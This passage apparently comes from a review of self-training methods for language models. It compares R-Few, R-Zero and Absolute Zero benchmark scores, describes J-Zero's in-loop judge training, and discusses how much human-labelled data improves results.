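*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes R-Few, which adds human-labelled examples to R-Zero's loop of writing and answering questions. The Challenger's prompt includes up to five of these examples when it writes a new question. The Solver trains on both the new questions and the human-labelled examples, which get extra weight. A majority vote still supplies the labels for the new questions, so nothing outside the model checks those labels.

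The scores are averages over nine benchmarks of maths and general reasoning, for two sizes of Qwen3. The last row shows General-Reasoner, which was trained on the full dataset from which R-Few takes its examples.

| Training | Labelled examples | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the dataset | about 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
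| R-Few, 5% of the dataset | about 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The human examples raised R-Zero's scores by 1.4 to 3.0 points, though the 3.0-point gain falls to 2.2 without one small maths competition benchmark. Yu, Liang and colleagues did not report results for a model trained on only the 11,600 labelled examples, so we can't tell from the table how much the self-written questions contributed. In a separate test, leaving the Challenger untrained lowered the 8B model's maths scores by two to three points, which suggests that the questions did help.

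Human examples in the prompt seem to work by preserving coverage. In R-Zero, a measure of question variety fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then rose, but only because the questions became extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. With human examples, variety and length both stayed stable. Examples from a subject also tended to improve the model most in that subject, so the choice of examples partly determines what the model learns.

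Absolute Zero did slightly worse than R-Zero in this comparison, even though a program computed its labels and R-Zero's were often wrong. The comparison is rough because the Absolute Zero scores come from another group's paper. But it suggests that correct labels on a narrow range of tasks may help no more than unreliable labels on a wider range.

### When nothing can settle the answer

Tasks like creative writing and personal advice have no answer key. The usual substitute is a judge, a model trained to score responses by how much people would like them. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, used a judge's scores as the reward in a loop like R-Zero's. When the judge stayed fixed, the model improved for about three rounds and then stopped. They think the model had reached the limit of the judge's ability to detect differences in quality. The theory of biased verifiers would predict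 this plateau.

Their remedy is to train the judge inside the loop on pairs of answers, ranked by how the model produced them. The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. An answer the model builds from solved parts of a problem should beat one it writes in a single attempt. With this training, the scores kept rising for ten rounds. The average on open-ended tasks was 20.8, compared with 16.4 for a fixed judge and 9.6 before training.

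Chu and colleagues tested the assumed orders by asking Claude Opus 4.8, a separate and much stronger model, which answer in each pair was better. It preferred the Solver's answer in 88% of pairs in the first round and in about 66% later. It preferred the answer built from parts in only 21% of pairs in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth round, so the judge's early training labels for these pairs were mostly wrong. That share reached 70% to 80% in later rounds.

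The method relied on existing preference data, because its judge was a ready-made 8-billion-parameter model already trained on a large set of preferences. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark scores to decide when to stop training, which probably inflates the results of every method in the comparison.

### Labels and what they buy

The gain per label falls quickly. For the 4B model in the R-Few table, the first 2,300 labelled examples raised the score by 1.7 points and the next 9,300 raised it by 0.8. The remaining 220,000 or so labels in the full dataset added another 3.6 points, though with a different training method. The 8B model scored no higher with the full dataset than with 5% of it.

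Self-labelled examples also help less when there are more true labels. On three tasks, Gu and colleagues found that adding pseudo-demonstrations improved performance by an average of 10.5% with 64 true examples and 4.7% with 500.

People can sometimes label data quickly enough to make self-labelling unattractive. If a person needs half a minute to sort a bank message, 770 messages take about six and a half hours. Casanueva and colleagues' classifier scored 85.2% with that many true labels, about seven points above GPT-4o-mini with only its own labels in the prompt, though the two scores come from different models and test sets. An expert may need an hour to answer a single graduate-level science question, and filtering by true answers helped most on that task.
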